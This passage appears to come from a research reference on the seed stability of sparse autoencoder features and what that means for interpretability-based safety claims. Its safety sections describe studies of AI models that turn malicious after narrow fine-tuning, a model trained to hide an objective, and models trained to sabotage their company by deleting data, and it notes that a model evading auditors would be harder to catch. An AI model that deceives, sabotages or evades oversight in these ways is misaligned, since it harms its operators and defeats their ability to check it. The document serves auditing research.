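The tests on real activations compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 (another vision model), GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, and each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. ConSDL's mean matched cosine was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the six baselines. The weak Matryoshka results lower that average, and ConSDL's lead over the best baseline for each model was only 1.9%. Its lead in the correlation between matched activations was larger, at 35.9% over the average and 13.3%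 over the best baseline.

Most of ConSDL's advantage over the best baselines comes from the vision models. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.8% worse than the best baseline on decoder directions and 1.1% better on activations, although the two best scores can come from different types of SAE.

Unlike the weight penalty, ConSDL improved agreement without shrinking the dictionary. In the largest CLIP setting, it learned about 9,000 latents with an average cosine above 0.7 to their matches, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. It also had almost no dead or duplicate latents, and its reconstruction was similar to the baselines'. Some of the extra latents are narrower versions of a broad ReLU latent. For one that fires on beer bottles and related objects, ConSDL had five counterparts, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

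The comparison favours ConSDL in two ways. Choi and colleagues chose the ConSDL setting with the highest product of matched cosine and usable latents among those close to the target sparsity, so they tuned it partly on the score they report. They tuned ReLU SAEs in the same way, but for TopK they only set $k$ to the target. These choices probably don't explain all of ConSDL's advantage, since several other ConSDL settings also beat the best baseline in a check on CLIP.

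The second caveat is that ConSDL takes about 8 to 10 times as long to train per token as TopK and about 20 times as long to run afterwards, not counting the model that supplies the activations. All methods trained on the same amount of data, so TopK used far less computation. Longer training improves agreement between TopK SAEs, and a TopK run on ten times as many tokens might close part of the gap with ConSDL. Choi and colleagues also caution that they have not tested models with billions of parameters.

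### Combining several runs

Mutual feature regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Marks and colleagues reasoned that features replicated across runs are more likely to be real. But because the training objective rewards agreement, agreement among SAEs trained together is not independent evidence that their features are real. A fair test would train two separate groups and compare a dictionary from one with a dictionary from the other.

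*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs by bagging and boosting. In its simplest form, bagging puts all the latents from independently trained SAEs into one large dictionary. Boosting generally trains each new SAE on the errors of the earlier ones. Bagging should make a dictionary more complete. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs will contain it. But bagging also accumulates unstable features. If each run has 16,384 latents and 10% of them are unstable, ten runs would contribute about 16,000 latents that mostly don't recur.

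Gerasimov and colleagues keep only the features that recur most often across source runs. They pool the features of all source SAEs, skipping any whose cosine similarity with a feature already in the pool is at least 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The dictionary of recurring features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. On standard tests, the dictionary of recurring features scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on probing (0.673 against 0.656) and explanations (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly lower on two tests that remove latents.

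A modest number of source runs was enough. Building a pool from ten runs takes about ten times as much compute as training one SAE, similar to ConSDL, but the finished SAE still has a fast one-pass encoder.

This agreement is more discovered than imposed, because the source runs start from different weights and don't influence each other. The result is still partly circular, since the method selects features because they recur. Building two pools from separate sets of runs and comparing the resulting dictionaries would avoid this. Stability may also depend on keeping the final training brief, since longer training could move more features toward less repeatable directions. The source runs also used the same text in the same order, so some features may recur only for that reason.

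## Stability checks for safety claims

No training method yet makes a large dictionary fully repeatable, so researchers who base a safety claim on one have to work out how much the claim depends on the seed. Some claims need an SAE only to find a direction, which the researchers then test in other ways. Other claims would fail if an SAE trained with a different seed lacked the feature.

### The toxic persona latent

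Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and $k=64$ on the residual stream at the middle layer, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then narrowed down the latents in stages:

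- They compared average activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that rose most across nine misaligned models.
- They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
- They tuned the strength separately for each of the 40, with a cap of 10% on incoherence, and kept the 10 strongest.

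The strongest latent fires on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main experiments. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment tests still measured 0% misalignment.

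Wang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning seed, but all these results come from one SAE. A second SAE might contain the same latent, several narrower ones or nothing similar. Four of the ten latents concern different kinds of sarcasm, and their decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents. Another SAE training run could plausibly divide sarcasm into three or six latents, so the list of ten describes this SAE and not necessarily GPT-4o.

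The broader account, that fine-tuning amplifies a character the model learned in pretraining, has support that doesn't depend on the seed. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which they could observe without a dictionary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found persona features in four open-weight models, and individual features could again increase or reduce misalignment. New models need new dictionaries, so this replication supports the general account better than a second seed on GPT-4o would, although it can't show that the original latent would recur.

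### Other uses of a single dictionary

A smaller study, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applied one public SAE to a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, 43 features separated responses that concealed something from responses that confessed it. The difference replicated on another release of the dataset, but only when the author measured the assistant's responses alone. The correction guards against chance findings among the latents of one dictionary, but it doesn't show which latents another dictionary would contain. The same difference could appear in 60 latents with more feature splitting, or in 20 with less.

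The seed mattered less in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. Because Anthropic knew the objective, it could check the teams' answers directly, so the teams only needed the SAE to help them decide where to look.

Companies also use SAEs in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic experimented with using SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, reports that for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find latents that affected the output. The latents' labels include "strategic manipulation" and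 "avoiding suspicion". One SAE is enough to give an investigator such leads, but not to show that the latents are the model's own concepts.

### Directions that change behaviour

A steering result is about a fixed direction, which anyone with access to the model can add to its activations again, so retraining the SAE can't make the result false. Causal tests on the frozen dictionary are therefore enough to show that a direction affects behaviour.

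By the same reasoning, steering can't show that the direction is one of the model's own features. Let $b$ be a score for some behaviour and $g$ its gradient with respect to the activation vector. A small push of size $s$ along direction $v$ changes the score by about

$$\Delta b \approx s\, g\cdot v.$$

Directions with the same dot product with $g$ have the same effect. In two dimensions with $g=(1,0)$, the directions $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ steer equally well, but their cosine similarity is −0.28. Two seeds could therefore produce latents that both pass the steering test but don't match each other.

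Steering tests also have weaknesses. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic feature extraction and steering on Llama 3.1 with public SAEs, but found that the results were sensitive to layer, steering strength and context. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for SAE features, adds that demonstrations often push a latent to five or ten times its typical activation, which may not reflect normal computation, and that researchers rarely measure what else changes. The cap on incoherence in the GPT-4o experiments partly addresses this problem.

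Selection can also inflate the effect. Wang and colleagues chose their ten latents by steering on the same 44 prompts that they used for the main misalignment scores, and the highest of 1,000 noisy scores are always partly due to luck. The same latents suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models and changed behaviour on a broader set of prompts. These two results are less likely to be inflated because the selection didn't use them.

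*Case Study* treats low agreement between seeds as an upper limit on the validity of SAE features, but this limit applies only to claims about which features a model has.

### How many runs a feature claim needs

To claim that the model has a feature, a researcher needs evidence that independent runs keep finding it. If the reappearance probability is $p$, the chance of a match in all of $N$ other runs is $p^N$. Values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5% are implausible after $N$ matches, which gives a 95% lower bound of

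$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/N}.$$

The same reasoning gives an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/N}$ when no run has a match.

| Other runs | Lower bound if all match | Upper bound if none match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A feature that matches in three runs out of three could still be missing from well over half of all runs. With ten runs, a single miss lowers the one-sided 95% confidence bound on the match rate from 0.74 to 0.61. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 0.95, the level at which Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable, takes 59 runs without a miss.

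A stability check must match features across seeds on the property that the safety claim is about. In the physics networks of *PhysSAE*, matched decoder directions from different seeds had a mean cosine of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. But every latent had a counterpart in the other runs, and their activations correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 on average. A claim about when those latents fire might therefore hold under a new seed, but a claim about their directions would not. The correlations need their own baseline, though, because fairly high values could arise by chance among 512 latents when the networks' activations vary in only about three to five effective dimensions.

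### Shared text and late choices

The bounds in the table assume that the runs are independent and that the researcher chose the feature before seeing the matches. Published seed studies often break the first assumption by training every run on the same text in the same order. The bounds then apply only to new seeds trained on that text in that order.

Suppose a feature appears in every run on half of all suitable text collections and in no run on the other half. A researcher with a favourable collection would see 59 matches in 59 runs and report a bound of 0.95, but another group using its own text would have only a 0.5 chance of finding the feature. Giving each run its own text avoids this problem, although the language model then has to produce fresh activations for each run. Ten matches in ten such runs support a bound of 0.74 for new text as well as new seeds. Running two seeds on each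 of five text collections can show whether a miss came from the seed or the text, but it provides only five samples of text, so the bound is 0.55 even if every run matches.

Late choices can do even more damage. Among 1,000 features with a reappearance probability of 0.5, about 125 will match in three runs out of three, and about one will match in ten out of ten. Anyone who picks a feature because it matched can't use the table. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates $m$:

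$$p_{\min}=\left(\frac{0.05}{m}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Ten perfect matches give a bound of only 0.37 for a feature picked from 1,000 candidates, the same bound that three matches give for a feature named in advance.

Choosing a feature for reasons other than its stability does not bias a later stability test. Wang and colleagues selected their latents by steering, so they could test the toxic persona latent fairly on newly trained SAEs without any correction. If they tested all ten latents and wanted bounds that hold for all of them at once, ten matches in ten new SAEs would give each latent a lower bound of 0.59 on its match rate. They would also have to fix the matching rule before testing, because lowering the cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 after a failure can turn a miss into a match.

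### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that supposedly carries out one of the model's computations. A claim about a circuit is subject to the uncertainty of every feature in it. If a circuit has ten features and each reappears independently with probability 0.9, all ten reappear in a new run 35% of the time. At 0.75, the average that Gerasimov and colleagues measured on GPT-2, all ten reappear 6% of the time.

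The conclusion of an analysis should recur across dictionaries, such as which information the model uses, where it combines that information, and what happens when someone intervenes. Requiring the same ten latents to recur would often be too strict, because another dictionary might describe the same computation in finer or coarser pieces. To test whether the conclusion recurs, a researcher has to repeat the whole analysis with each dictionary, including the steps that select, prune and label the latents.

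Retraining a dictionary with a new seed can repeat only the first part of an analysis, as in the work of Venhoff and colleagues. Their 15 SAE categories for one of nine reasoning models were stable across seeds. But their main conclusion, that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, also depends on later steps. They used the categories to train steering vectors for each base model, then measured how much steering narrowed the gap between the base and reasoning models. Steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained on another model's reasoning.

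They trained three sets of steering vectors for each model and kept the set that did best on separate held-out problems. They didn't report running the final comparison with each of the five dictionaries. The difference between 76% and 11% is large and comes from four models of each kind, so a new seed seems unlikely to reverse it. If the difference were smaller, the final comparison would need to be repeated with every dictionary.

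### Showing that a feature is absent

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no dangerous feature of a given kind. If each run finds the feature with probability $q$, the chance that $N$ runs all miss it is $(1-q)^N$.

| Chance of finding it in one run | Runs needed to cut the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

These figures cover one feature. For a 95% chance of finding all of 20 independent features that each appear in a quarter of runs, auditors would need 21 runs. They also have to recognise a feature when it appears. If they recognise it half of the time, independently in each run, the number of runs needed for a single feature rises from 11 to 23.

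A bigger difficulty is that $q$ is unknown for a feature that nobody has found. It could be zero, and then more runs wouldn't help. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* notes that its method finds only existing features that fine-tuning amplifies or suppresses, so it would miss features that form during fine-tuning. An SAE trained from any seed would also miss a feature that never fires on its training text.

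Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower bound of roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ unseen species, where $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If ten SAE runs produced 400 features that appeared in only one run and 200 that appeared in exactly two, the estimate would be about 400 or more unseen features. Latents that represent nothing would inflate this estimate, so an auditor can't read it as a count of real concepts, but can still treat it as a warning that the search is far from complete.

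The GPT-4o study gives examples of gaps in coverage. The researchers repeated their first step without the 44 evaluation prompts, ranking latents only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, as an auditor who didn't know what to look for might. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, but two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. The toxic persona latent also activated fairly weakly in models fine-tuned on human-written data, some of which gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. Those models were often incoherent too, and Wang and colleagues doubt that this is the same phenomenon. Still, monitoring only this latent would have missed the misaligned answers.

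The most direct way to measure an audit's coverage is to plant a known problem and see whether the audit finds it. Anthropic did this in a blind auditing game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company during internal use, for example by deleting data. The same approach could measure how often an SAE-based search finds a planted feature. Small samples limit the conclusion here too, since catching all three models would put the lower bound on the detection rate at only 0.37. The three models also did not try to evade auditors, and a model that did would presumably be harder to catch.

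### Precedents in statistics

Statisticians have dealt with unstable methods for decades. In stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, one repeats a variable-selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables chosen in at least a share $\pi$ of them. If each round selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, the expected number of wrong choices $V$ satisfies

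$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

The method works well for finding safety-relevant latents within one dictionary. With $p=2.1$ million latents, $q=1{,}000$ and $\pi=0.9$, the expected number of false selections is at most 0.6. The theorem assumes that all irrelevant latents are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful because related latents tend to be selected together. It also requires the same list of variables in every round. Latents from different seeds have no common list, so the formula can't replace retraining.

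ICASSO, a method that Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, uses clustering to deal with the missing list. It was designed for independent component analysis, another way of splitting signals into parts, whose results also depend on the random start. The user runs the analysis many times, with new starting points, resampled data or both, then pools all the components and clusters them by similarity. A tight cluster that stands apart from the others indicates a reliable component. A cluster's stability index is the average similarity within it minus the average similarity between its members and everything outside. For instance, a cluster with averages of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.7. The most central member represents the cluster.

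Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of recurring features closely resembles this method. Full clustering is harder at the scale of SAEs, because ten runs with 16,384 latents per run give about 13 billion pairs. Researchers would probably have to cluster only the neighbours of the latents they care about.

Consensus matrix factorization tests stability across random starts without matching components between runs. Jean-Philippe Brunet and colleagues used it in 2004 to group tumour samples by gene activity. They factorized the data from many random starts, assigned each sample to a group in each run, and recorded how often each pair of samples ended up together. Frequencies near 0 or 1 mean that the grouping is stable, and frequencies in between mean that it depends on the start. They also used the stability of the groupings to choose the number of components.

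A version of this check for SAEs could count the runs in which two pieces of text activate a common latent. If two jailbreak prompts did so in nearly every run, one could say the SAEs group them reliably, even if the latents point in different directions each time. This would suit claims about what a model treats as similar, but not steering, which needs a particular direction.

These older methods vary the starting point, the data sample or both between runs, and they report a result for each component or pair of samples as well as an overall score. SAE studies could adopt both practices without new theory.

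### Reporting and pre-registration

Song and colleagues want researchers to report PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They consider this most important for new SAE designs, benchmarks and dictionaries that many projects share. Because many users rely on a single latent, publishers of shared SAEs could also report how many other runs each latent reappeared in. Users could then look up the relevant latents instead of retraining the SAE.

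In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. *Case Study* gives an example of how to make a claim falsifiable. Someone who claims to have found a deception feature could state in advance that the claim fails if steering along that feature doesn't increase deceptive outputs, or if an SAE trained from another seed has no similar feature.

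Researchers can make such a commitment binding by pre-registering it, which means recording the predictions before the data exist. *PhysSAE* includes a rare example. The researchers developed their analysis on one set of equations, then wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the code. Before training any network on the held-out equations, they stored a timestamped record with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. All five main predictions held on three new equations, and 23 of 24 individual items passed. Because the predictions were on record, the researchers also had to report failures elsewhere. They had expected removing a feature linked to a physical quantity to do more harm than removing other features, but the opposite happened for one equation.

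For a safety claim, the record could contain the latent's decoder direction, the matching rule, the number of runs, the training text and the number of matches that counts as success. Recording these takes almost no effort and directly addresses the late-choice problem. *PhysSAE* acknowledges that a weakness remains because the same team wrote the predictions after doing the development work, and it says an independent replication would be more convincing.

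### The case against retraining everything

Retraining in every case would take a lot of compute. Training the GPT-4o dictionary ten more times would mean processing activations from about 1.4 trillion tokens. Comparing full dictionaries of that size would also be impractical, because one-to-one matching that takes three hours for 65,536 latents would take about 11 years for 2.1 million.

Most claims can be checked without comparing entire dictionaries. Testing ten latents only requires finding the nearest neighbours of ten directions in each new dictionary, which takes seconds. The new SAEs could also be smaller. Training compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of latents, so ten SAEs with 65,536 latents each would take about a third as much compute as one with 2.1 million. Finding a match in most of them would be good evidence that the feature recurs, but failing to find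 one would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because smaller dictionaries have less room for rare features.

For one-off projects, Song and colleagues accept that money may be better spent on longer training or a wider search over settings than on a second seed. They ask only that researchers who skip the comparison list this as a limitation. Requiring seed agreement everywhere might also create false confidence, because a repeatable dictionary can still be wrong.

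The argument against retraining is strongest when the goal is discovery. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent in a single run should follow it up, because investigating it will show whether the lead was good. Dismissing it because a second run lacks it would mean losing the kind of rare feature that matters most. The argument is weak when a company cites features as evidence that a model is safe to release, because readers outside the company usually can't run the follow-up.

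### Working without a learned dictionary

Some methods avoid the SAE's seed. Arora and colleagues built a pipeline that traces circuits directly on MLP neurons, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes. Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies the same model works with the same units. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction error, because their contributions plus a fixed bias add up exactly to the MLP's output. The late-2026 evidence that most neurons have one main role makes this approach more attractive.

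The rest of the analysis still involves randomness. The circuit depends on the sample of prompts and on the cut-off for including a neuron. Automated explanations of neurons, like those of latents, can change with the example texts. Retraining the language model from another seed would also give different neurons, which matters for claims about models in general but not for a claim about one particular model. A complete list of neurons is also not a complete list of concepts, since a concept may be spread over many neurons that each look harmless. And neurons don't help with the residual stream, where the toxic persona latent was found.

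If the concept is known in advance, a researcher can also use labelled examples to look for its direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a convex loss with a single minimum, so the seed has no effect on the final classifier. A simpler method subtracts the average activation on ordinary examples from the average on examples of the concept. With either method, the direction depends on the choice of examples instead of the seed.

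How much this matters depends on the sample size. Suppose that the activations have 768 dimensions with independent noise of variance 1 in each, that the true difference has length 5, and that there are $n$ examples of each kind. The squared length of the error is about $2\times768/n$, so two researchers with separate examples would find directions with a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{25}{25+1536/n}.$$

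The cosine is 0.94 with 1,000 examples of each kind but 0.62 with 100, which is below the usual threshold for a match. A small labelled dataset can therefore produce directions as unstable as those of a poorly trained SAE, though the problem is simpler to fix, by collecting more examples.

These methods can't replace SAEs in every role, because someone has to name the concept first. Wang and colleagues found that their SAE gave them a set of hypotheses at once and let them progress faster than simpler methods did. One sensible approach is to use an SAE to find a candidate, then collect labelled examples and check whether a method without a dictionary finds a direction with the same effect.

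### A checklist by type of claim

The following checklist is this reference's own synthesis and not an established standard. The numbers of runs are judgements based on the calculations above.

| Claim | Checks | New SAE runs |
|---|---|---|
| This direction affects behaviour | Steer at several strengths on prompts that played no part in choosing the direction. Compare with random directions and unrelated latents. Measure side effects. | None |
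| This monitor detects the behaviour | Measure misses and false alarms on new cases, including rare ones and attempts at evasion. Test again whenever the model or the SAE changes. | None |
| The model has this feature | Record the latent and the matching rule first. Use new text for each run. Compare activations and effects as well as directions. Report every miss, and run the same test on a randomised model. | At least 10, or 59 to support a probability of 0.95 |
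| This circuit is the mechanism | Repeat every step of the analysis with each dictionary. Predict the results of interventions before running them. Compare the conclusions, not only the latents. | At least 3 full repetitions, and more if the result is narrow |
| No dangerous feature exists | Plant known features and measure how often the search finds them. Use several types of SAE and text that could trigger the behaviour. Add behavioural tests and methods without a dictionary. | 11 if each run has a 25% chance of finding the feature, 299 if it has 1%, and no number is enough if the chance is zero |
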